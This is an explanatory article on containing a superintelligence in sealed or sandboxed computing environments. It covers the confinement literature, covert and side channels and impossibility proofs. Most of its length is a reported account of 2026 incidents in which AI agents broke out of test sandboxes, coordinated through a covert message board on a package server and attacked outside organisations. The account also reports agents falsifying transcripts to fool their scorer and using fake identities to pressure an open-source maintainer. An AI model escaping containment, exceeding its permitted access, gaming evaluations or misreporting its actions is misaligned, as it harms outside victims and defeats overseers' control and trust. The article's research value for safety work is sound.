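# Containing a superintelligence in a sealed computing environment

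## What a containment box is and what it has to stop

AI containment, also called AI boxing or AI confinement, means running an artificial intelligence behind barriers so that it can affect the world only through outputs that people have approved. The barriers, which together make up the box, may be software, hardware, a building or rules for the staff. Most writing on the subject concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

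The case for a box starts from ignorance. The builders of such a system would not know in advance whether its aims fitted theirs, so they would want to test it before release, and the test could itself be dangerous. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, posed the engineering question that follows: how to build a container in which people can safely test a system whose motives and abilities they do not know. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental tasks.)

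### Walls and channels

A sandbox is a software environment that limits what a program can reach. For example, a web browser's sandbox normally prevents web pages from reading the files on a laptop. The computer running a sandbox is usually connected to a network, so containment depends on the sandbox's code having no exploitable flaw. AI systems escaped from sandboxes in 2026. An air gap is a cruder but stronger barrier. An air-gapped computer has no cable or radio connection to any outside network, so people have to carry files to and from it by hand.

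The AI system inside the box is mostly a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, that were adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the system outside the box.

Information can cross a wall by several kinds of path. A legitimate channel is one that everyone knows exists and whose purpose they know, such as a prisoner's letters, which a guard reads before posting. A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect that gives information away, as when a neighbour notices a spinning electricity meter and concludes that somebody is at home. The American standards agency NIST lists running time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions among the effects that can reveal a program's secrets in this way. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that someone deliberately uses to communicate,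 as when two friends agree that a flowerpot on the balcony means "come up". A side channel can leak information to an attentive observer without the sender trying, but a boxed AI that worked at it could turn one of its machine's side effects into a covert channel. Engineers measure any such path by its channel capacity, the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information reliably.

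### From rented programs to boxed minds

The problem is older than the worry about superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, such as one that calculates taxes, on confidential data. The program might leak the data to its owner, generally without any sign, whereas wrong answers would at least give the customer evidence of a fault. Lampson wanted a way to run any program so that it could transmit information only to the customer who called it.

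Some leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a file left where the owner can collect it. Others are less obvious. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the bill can carry a message, though a strict format limits this to a few bits or tens of bits. A program also affects the speed of the computer it shares with other programs, which can observe the effect. Lampson drew on information theory to argue that however small this effect is, as long as it isn't zero, some encoding will get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

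Lampson's remedy begins with a condition, that the program keep no memory from one call to the next. Given that, a single rule is enough. Under *total isolation* the confined program may call no other program at all. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak, and put three more workable rules in its place:

- *Transitivity*: if the confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must run under confinement too.
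- *Masking*: the customer determines everything that the program feeds into legitimate and covert channels.
- *Enforcement*: the operating system makes the program keep to what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing it down.

The scheme requires someone to list every channel first, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to do this for a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson argued that designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing the covert ones seems to slow the system unreasonably. Much of modern containment uses a version of the less demanding alternative that Lampson had already proposed, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

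Confining an AI is easier than confining Lampson's program in one respect and harder in two. Lampson's program has an accomplice, its owner, who knows that a message is coming and how to read it, while a newly boxed AI has no such accomplice outside. But a system that learns over months or years is not memoryless, so it fails Lampson's opening condition. Lampson's rules also deliberately leave the path to the customer open. He had no reason to protect customers from what they read, but the person reading a superintelligence's output may be the weakest part of the box.

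Chalmers made that the centre of the problem. In a 2009 talk, recorded in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed creating AI inside simulated worlds under four maxims: simulate, provide no "red pills" (ways out, after the film *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slow. The 2010 paper developed the idea and largely took it back. Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI is useful only if people can observe it, and observing it already lets information out. Of a superintelligence, he wrote that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." The people outside will presumably have some way to give it more access, and if it could talk to them, it would find the words that made them use it. If it could not talk but had read human texts, it could model human psychology and behave so that observers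 chose to let it out. The designers must therefore stop information from leaking in as well, but they cannot do this completely, because the simulated world itself bears marks of its design.

This argument assumes that for any group of guards, some message would sway them, and that a mind far enough above ours would find it. Neither assumption is absurd, but Chalmers did not demonstrate either. The conclusion also weakens as the permitted messages get shorter. Chalmers was much more hopeful about systems only somewhat above human level. He expected at least an initial period in which people could watch them without handing over control, and he recommended virtual worlds for that reason.

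In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Yampolskiy treated Chalmers's leakproofing as a case of Lampson's confinement problem and proposed a protocol for asking a boxed AI questions with restricted answers. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped the protocol would give researchers "a little more time". Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined Oracles, AIs that only answer questions, in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They judged that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

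Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy moved the subject from philosophy towards engineering. Their follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), divides the work into seven problems: modelling the threat, balancing security against usability, choosing concrete mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires (monitors that shut the system down when something looks wrong), and graceful degradation (the box as a whole survives the failure of a part). They wanted several different kinds of layer, with alarms between them, because any single layer may contain a bug.

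### Three different failures

The "escape" of an AI can mean any of at least three events, and a defence against one may do nothing to prevent another.

In the smallest breach, the system stays where it is, but information leaves the box by a path that nobody approved. Lampson's defences are to find the channels, block them, and limit the capacity of those that remain.

The weights can also get out, allowing a copy to run on computers that the box's owners do not control. The size of the weights helps the defender. Suppose they fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and the box leaks a thousand bits per second. A page of text would get out in about sixteen seconds, but the weights would take roughly 250 years. To keep the weights in for twenty years, the designers would have to hold the total leak below about 12,700 bits per second, which is far easier than stopping it entirely. This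 calculation assumes that the whole file must get out, and that it does so through the leak. Limiting the leak does not stop a thief with a disk drive, and Babcock and colleagues expected any laboratory with a working prototype to attract espionage. Locks, searches and staff vetting matter more against theft than any limit on signals.

The remaining failure requires no leak, because people carry out the system's wishes, knowingly or not. An employee might release the system for ideological reasons or because it made a good offer. A research team might build one of the system's designs without understanding its real effect. Babcock and colleagues added that the action that frees a system, such as plugging something in, may look harmless to whoever performs it. They also explained that an air gap is not enough, because it does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from tampering.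 If a system can falsify its own safety tests, the staff may release it themselves, believing that they are following procedure. This failure needs different defences: restricted answers, few and well-trained gatekeepers (the people who read the output or could release the system), and test equipment that the system cannot reach.

One of these failures can also lead to another. A short message that reaches the right person may persuade them to carry out the weights. So even if a leakage limit means a terabyte would take centuries to get out, it protects the weights only if the people who can read the system's messages are disciplined enough not to carry them out.

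### What a useful box has to let through

A containment box would be safest if nobody ever observed the system inside, but then the system would be useless. People can use the system only through its outputs, and every output gives it a way to affect the world outside. Designers can limit how much information the outputs carry, but tighter limits make the system less useful.

Yampolskiy gives an example of a very narrow output channel. Scientists have two equally promising candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test, and they ask the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit that people could have guessed by luck, and it may save three years. It is hard to hide anything in one bit, but it is also hard to get much of what people would want from a superintelligence this way, because somebody must already have found both candidates.

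Small outputs add up, too. A laboratory that took a thousand yes-or-no answers a day for twenty years would let out about 7.3 million bits, roughly the text of a long novel. The system could reach that upper limit only if it were free to choose every answer and remembered what it had already sent. Toby Ord proposed removing the memory by using an Oracle that answers only yes or no and that its keepers reset after every answer. This is close to Lampson's memoryless program. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) asked whether even that system might find a way out.

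Babcock and colleagues sorted defences by what they cost the people working with the system.

| Level | Examples | Cost to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one) | Little; simple and convenient |
| Medium | Specialised hardware, outside supervision in real time, no build-up of information about the researchers between runs | Modest; within the same order of magnitude |
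| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, a very inaccessible data centre, homomorphic encryption (computing on data without decrypting it) | Severe loss of speed and function |

They thought light containment unlikely to suffice for a superintelligence, and they expected that developers in a race could not adopt heavy containment without falling behind. A competitive laboratory therefore has the most reason to skip the measures that might be strong enough. A researcher who keeps running into the box's limits may also disable an essential safeguard in order to get on with the work.

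Inputs pose the same dilemma. Teaching a system what people value might make it safe without a box, but the system would need information about people's preferences. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that the same information would help it manipulate people.

### Whether it holds, and for how long

"Could a box contain a superintelligence?" combines two questions. The first is whether any box could hold such a system at all, even for a day. Chalmers's argument about persuasion bears on this, as does the possibility that a superintelligence might use physics that nobody yet knows. So does the theorem that Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) to argue that containment is impossible in principle. If any of these arguments fully succeeds, it hardly matters how long the confinement is meant to last.

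A box that holds today may not hold after the system inside has improved for two decades. This is the harder test, and even proponents of containment are pessimistic about it. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Babcock and colleagues agreed that it is no long-term solution, but valued it as a tool for testing systems while researchers work on more robust kinds of safety. Turchin (2021) modeled the best possible box on the layered safety engineering of nuclear power plants, and still expected it to hold systems near human level rather than a superintelligence.

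A boxed system would not necessarily improve, because, as Chalmers noted, the computer that runs a simulated world limits the speed and capacity of whatever lives in it. But better software could make the system more capable on the same machines, and over twenty years the owners would be tempted to install faster ones. Even if the system never changed, the risk of failure would accumulate. If an intact box has a 5% chance of failing in any given year, its chance of lasting twenty years is about 36%, and the yearly risk would rise if the system grew more capable.

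## Software isolation and the escapes of 2026

Nobody has run a superintelligence in a box, so the box's yearly chance of failure is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from the sandboxes in which laboratories test their most capable models. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents (models with tools for running commands) had acted from inside a test environment against real people or organisations on the internet. All of these sandboxes ran on networked computers, so the cases are direct evidence about software isolation but only indirect evidence about air gaps.

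### The layers of a sandbox

The innermost barrier around an agent is usually a container. It gives a program its own files and hides the rest of the machine, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can escape its container and access everything else on the machine. In March, AISI introduced what it called the first benchmark to test systematically whether AI agents can break out this way.

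A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it has its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. Hypervisors are usually smaller than kernels and expose less code to attack.

Outside both, a firewall lets through only approved network connections. An agent that can't reach anything can't do much work, so designers approve a few internal services. A common one is a package server, which supplies the ready-made pieces of software that other programs need.

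These services weaken the sandbox. A package server often has the internet connection that the sandbox lacks, because it needs to download new packages. If a flaw lets the program inside misuse that connection, the firewall won't block the traffic, because it comes from a machine that is allowed to connect out. Lampson's rule of transitivity means that the package server needs confining too, and that containment depends on every approved service.

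Suppose, for illustration, that the container, the virtual machine and the firewall each have a 10% chance of failing against some attacker, and that they fail independently. The attacker then gets through all three one time in a thousand. If the attacker can also reach, from inside, a service that connects to the outside and has its own 10% chance of failing, the overall chance of escape rises to about 10%. Each further such service adds another way to bypass the three layers. A service shared by many sandboxes also connects them to one another.

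### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the fullest account. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block such work. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the escape and break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, also took part.

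The sandboxes had the layers described above. Each agent worked in its own container, network controls blocked direct access to the internet, and an internal package server supplied software.

OpenAI had warnings. On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server in case some other agent had a copy. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

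A month later, on June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the wider network, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. The episode ended on July 4, when the volume of the agents' activity made the server unavailable. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login and reported the flaw to the server's developer. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the message board.

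The rebuilt server contained the agents for less than two days. It came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 on July 8. Over the following days, they escaped through previously unknown flaws in the server. On July 9, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection as intended, but the agent then went through the package server instead.

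Once outside, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them together with weaknesses in the company's systems. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

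Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 an alarm went off about agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, and on July 20 investigators matched the stolen credentials and realised the two companies might be looking at the same incident. The alarm came eleven days after the agents regained internet access and nearly eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw agents online without permission.

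The July 19 activity was a separate isolation failure. In one run, agents escaped a container using a publicly known flaw in the operating system. In another, a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control. Lampson's condition of no memory between calls was therefore not met, because the shared server kept these files even if each agent started afresh.

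### What drove the agents

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had suspected that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI also found that agents joined the board more often when their task was harder or they had longer to work on it.

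OpenAI let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they read about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files with the help of AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation attributed about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

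The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI described the agents as looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. At the same time, they tried to falsify the record of what they had done.

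This second version is more troubling for containment. Babcock and colleagues had warned that a system might tamper with its own safety tests, and these agents put a great deal of effort into something close to that. Wijk and colleagues found places in about 7% of the transcripts where an agent had made the record show something other than what it had done. These were small trials and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no sign that agents could alter stored transcripts afterwards. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure, unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read.

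The number of agents also raised the chance of an escape. Suppose an isolated agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out. With 20,000 agents at work, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, and if they share a message board, the others soon learn how it was done. Unlike Lampson's tax program, these agents started without an accomplice, but they found some in the neighbouring boxes through a covert channel they had set up themselves.

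The agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, so the explanation of how the isolation failed relies on OpenAI's own report. A less significant limit is that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' text, though the investigators stated that they had disclosed any important removals.

People who studied the case also disagreed about how surprising it was. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* says that breaking into Hugging Face took no more skill than researchers already knew the best models had. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". Both can be right, because if the models already had the skill in the spring, the new development in July was that a large group of agents used it for days while nobody stopped them.

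### Two cases without a broken wall

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests used environments run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until the review in July. The earliest incidents dated from April.

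The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company whose web address matched the target's name, and broke into that company instead. It later recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early on, it had correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that the whole environment was staged. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

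Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how well isolation works, because no barrier was in place in those six runs. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It also cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better, since only the newest of the three stopped. But AISI reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models.

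AISI had its own incident at the end of July. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the 122 tests it ran with seven models, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

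In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The same behaviour had produced OpenAI's message board, but this time it occurred at a different organisation and mostly with a different company's model.

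AISI said explicitly that no agent had escaped its sandbox or tried to. The agents used a connection the institute had given them, but for purposes it had not foreseen.

| Case | What the designers intended | How the agents got through | Type of failure | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, message board from May | Agents isolated from one another | A package server with a shared login | Permitted path | About two weeks |
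| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July | No open internet access | Unknown flaws in the permitted package server | Defeated barrier | Eleven days |
| Anthropic and Irregular, from April | No internet access | A connection left open by mistake | Misconfiguration | Up to about three months |
| AISI, July | Internet access for downloading tools | The same internet access | Permitted path | Up to three days |

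Each kind of failure needs a different repair. Preventing misconfiguration is routine and takes little effort, since someone only has to check every connection from the inside before each test. Designers have to decide whether they need each permitted path, then watch how agents use the ones they keep. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is building monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Stopping an agent that can defeat barriers is harder. OpenAI removed the package server from the affected research environment, moved risky code into virtual machines, and put a second set of network controls outside the first so that one failure would not open both.

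OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But an alarm did go off on June 27, and people looked into it and let the run continue. The more important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

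At all three organisations, some of the trouble began when an agent could not complete its task in the intended way. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. Two of Anthropic's three incidents started when Claude could not reach its fictional target. AISI found that faulty prompts had led agents in several runs to believe that no permitted solution existed, but that agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. A containment box could also block a task. If a boxed system's work required something available only outside, the system would have a reason to look for a way out, even if it had no interest in freedom.

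### What a sealed machine would have changed

An air gap would have protected Hugging Face, because agents reached every outside victim over a live connection and an air-gapped machine has none. Staff could have stocked a package server from disks carried in by hand, and an agent that took complete control of it would have gained only old software. On this reading, the incidents of 2026 show that laboratories isolated their tests loosely, not that isolation fails. The limited record supports it, since no AI crossed an air gap in any of these cases.

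But much of what went wrong in July could have happened in a sealed room. The agents would still have taken over a virtual machine, found one another through shared services, and left tools for their successors. Most importantly, they could still have worked on the transcripts and the scorer, which an air gap does not protect.

An AI in a sealed environment can also learn about the people running it. In an experiment that AISI described in April, an AI agent in a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. It also inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Chalmers had argued that a simulated world bears marks of its designers. An ordinary research computer apparently bears many such marks too, and disconnecting it from the network would not erase those already on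 it.

Anthropic's staff believed their environment was sealed and told the model so, but for months they were wrong. An air gap is easier to verify than a firewall because staff can look for cables and radios, but they have to actually make that check and repeat it after each change to the equipment.

The absence of any air-gap escape in 2026 should not be reassuring either, because these agents had an easier way out and no reason to try a harder one. They were also fairly mild adversaries. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) drew the same conclusion about OpenAI's agents, which were trying to get a good score. A system that wanted to escape for its own reasons could be more patient, and it might avoid crashing a server, which is how OpenAI's agents gave themselves away in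 July.

Laboratories connect their sandboxes to the internet because agents need packages and web pages to do useful work, and the industry still disagrees about whether that is worth the risk. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers doubted whether better security controls alone could prevent another escape as agents become more capable. That doubt seems justified for networked sandboxes but applies only partly to sealed machines, because an air gap removes a whole class of escape routes, while a patch closes only one.

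### How good the attackers have become

How long any software barrier holds depends on the attacker's skill. AISI measures that skill on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had completed the hardest range the institute had built.

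AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls. The designers had planted a route for the attacker to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. They also had Zero Energy's design reviewed for security, so a model had to discover weaknesses that they did not know were there. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve successes do not prove that it would always succeed, but if its true success rate were below 78%, it would win all 12 runs less than one time in twenty.

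The conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. Switching off the safeguards was the right test for a box, because its strength shouldn't depend on the safeguards of the system inside it. The absence of defenders makes the result look worse than it would be for a box with people watching it. A boxed system would also start with some access, since it already runs on the machine it has to escape.

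GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt. Yet it took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI described the research model that led the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" level for cyber capability. One criterion for that level is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The models that broke through software isolation in July were therefore weaker than those that laboratories were running by the end of the year.

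A company network is an easier target, however, because it has many machines and services that constantly exchange data, and a weakness in one can open the others. A box can be a single computer with very little software on it. One suite of tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes somewhat closer to that, because it has models attack real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, which Irregular calls Elite. Some targets were still out of reach for a model that could take over a whole company network, so a box's designers could try to use only parts that are as hard to attack, including software mathematically proved correct.

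## What can be proved about a box

Testing shows only how well a box has held against the attackers tried so far. A proof could also cover attackers that nobody has built yet. One published proof seems to rule out containment altogether, while others establish that certain software keeps programs apart exactly as its designers specified.

### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues based their impossibility argument on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some computer programs eventually stop, and others run forever. Turing showed that no single method can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

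In the paper's definition, a superintelligence is a program, R, that receives a description of the state of the world, D, and acts on the world in response. A control strategy contains R if it stops R whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and otherwise lets it run. To do this perfectly, the strategy needs a judge that can tell in advance, for any R and D, whether running the program would harm people. The proof shows that no such judge can exist:

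1. Suppose the judge exists and is right about every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm does harm if T stops and does none if T runs forever.
4. Ask the judge whether HaltHarm is harmful. A "yes" means that T stops, and a "no" means that it never does.
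5. The judge can therefore settle whether any program stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the judge cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could imitate any computer program, which would make predicting its behavior at least as hard as predicting the behavior of every program.

The core of the argument comes from Henry Gordon Rice, who proved in 1953 that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. Harming people is one such property. Being superintelligent is another, so Alfonseca and colleagues added that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived.

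### How far the theorem reaches

The proof is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a judge that never clears a harmful program and never stops a harmless one. A strategy that stopped every program would prevent all harm, but it would fail the paper's definition of containment because it would stop harmless programs too. The same is true of a cautious checker that clears only programs it can prove safe. Such a checker can work to a time limit, rejecting any program it hasn't proved safe within, say, an hour. Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that approximate methods exist, but wrote that these leave a small, positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. In a cautious checker, all of those errors can be rejections of harmless programs.

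The proof also assumes that running T is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues justified this by noting that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, is isolated from the external world. They therefore assumed a perfectly sealed computation and showed that nobody can always predict what will happen once its result triggers something outside. A wall that lets nothing through, or only one bit a day, doesn't depend on such predictions. The theorem is therefore relevant to whether to release a system or act on its advice, but has little bearing on whether the walls will hold.

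*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the different objection that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers need to understand only the particular program in front of them. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

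An example from the original paper supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols before stopping as any program of its size can. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 programs of one small size, five states, were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state cases with a machine-checked proof.

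The problem can still apply in full to a particular program if that program will run any other program it is given. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It added that even a person with pencil and paper could in principle work through any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work on. Building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs looks less realistic in 2026 than it did in 2021, because much of what AI agents now do is write and run new programs. However, those programs run on real machines, which are finite.

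### Finite machines and changing ones

A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it receives nothing from outside, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. So it is possible in principle to decide whether its program stops. In practice this rarely helps, since a memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 states.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to neural networks in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, someone could in theory check all 2^L inputs. For a 1,000-character prompt, at eight bits per character, that is about 10^2,408 inputs.

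Melo and colleagues therefore preferred to check outputs one at a time. A second program, the judge, checks each answer the network produces. If the judge rejects an answer, the user gets a harmless default instead. This guarantees that every answer satisfies the judge, but someone still has to write a judge that captures what people want. For a box, a judge that enforces a format, such as "yes" or "no", is easy to write. A judge that could tell whether a page of text would manipulate its reader would need to understand the reader, and perhaps the superintelligence as well.

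Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replied that verification remains difficult for finite systems. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can require an infeasible amount of computing, just as chess has a finite number of positions but too many to work through. Checking a safety property across all possible finite systems is still undecidable. This second result matters less to a box's designers, who have only one machine to check. It matters more if the system changes, because each version needs a new check.

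Gumbau Mezquita also proved that no algorithm can determine, for self-modifying systems in general, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next modification. Anyone who wanted proof that such a system stayed safe would have to freeze it, restrict the changes it could make, or stop and recheck it after every change. All of these measures make the system less useful, but a box at least lets its owners impose them.

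Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems shows that, for any checker that approves a system after finding it correct in a finite number of cases, some possible system will behave correctly in exactly those cases and wrongly in all others. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce such a system. But OpenAI's agents spent much of July trying to work out how their scorer judged them, which is the information a system would need to behave well only in the cases being checked.

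An older technique, proof-carrying code, does not require predicting what the system will do. The AI must attach a proof of safety to whatever it submits, and a simple program can check the proof, even though finding it may take great intelligence. Gumbau Mezquita noted that the checker will reject some safe actions because their proofs are too complex. The technique also works only if someone can define "safe" precisely, which is easier for software than for a new drug or a political proposal.

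### Yampolskiy's reading

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepted that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result only for arbitrary programs, and that safety researchers could in theory design a particular AI instead. But he expected that in practice people would face something close to an arbitrary one. A leading machine-learning conference drew more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop at the same event might draw 100. He therefore estimated a chance of about 1% that safety-minded researchers would create an early AGI. If they were ten times as productive as other researchers, the chance would rise to about 9%, leaving a 91% chance of an AI not designed for safety from the start.

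Attendance at a workshop is weak evidence for these numbers, and the argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. If careless people built an AI, it would be arbitrary in that nobody had designed it with safety in mind. But it would still be one particular program on one particular machine, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about it. Yampolskiy's practical worry doesn't depend on the theorem, though. Nobody writes a trained network's weights by hand, and the network may be far too opaque for anyone to prove much about what it will do.

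A year later, in *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) defined "uncontainability" more narrowly, as the inability to recognise a superintelligence's intent in advance and so prevent it from doing harm. They concluded that impossibility results of this type deny "100%-guarantees" of security, which is a fair summary of what the theorem supports. The theorem gives designers a good reason not to build a box that relies on judging intentions. They would do better to prove properties of the box's walls, which are much simpler than the superintelligence inside.

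### A kernel with a proof

The best-known proof about an isolation boundary concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small operating-system kernel that leaves most of the system's work to separate programs. A flaw in any kernel can break the isolation that depends on it, as one did when OpenAI's agents escaped a container in July.

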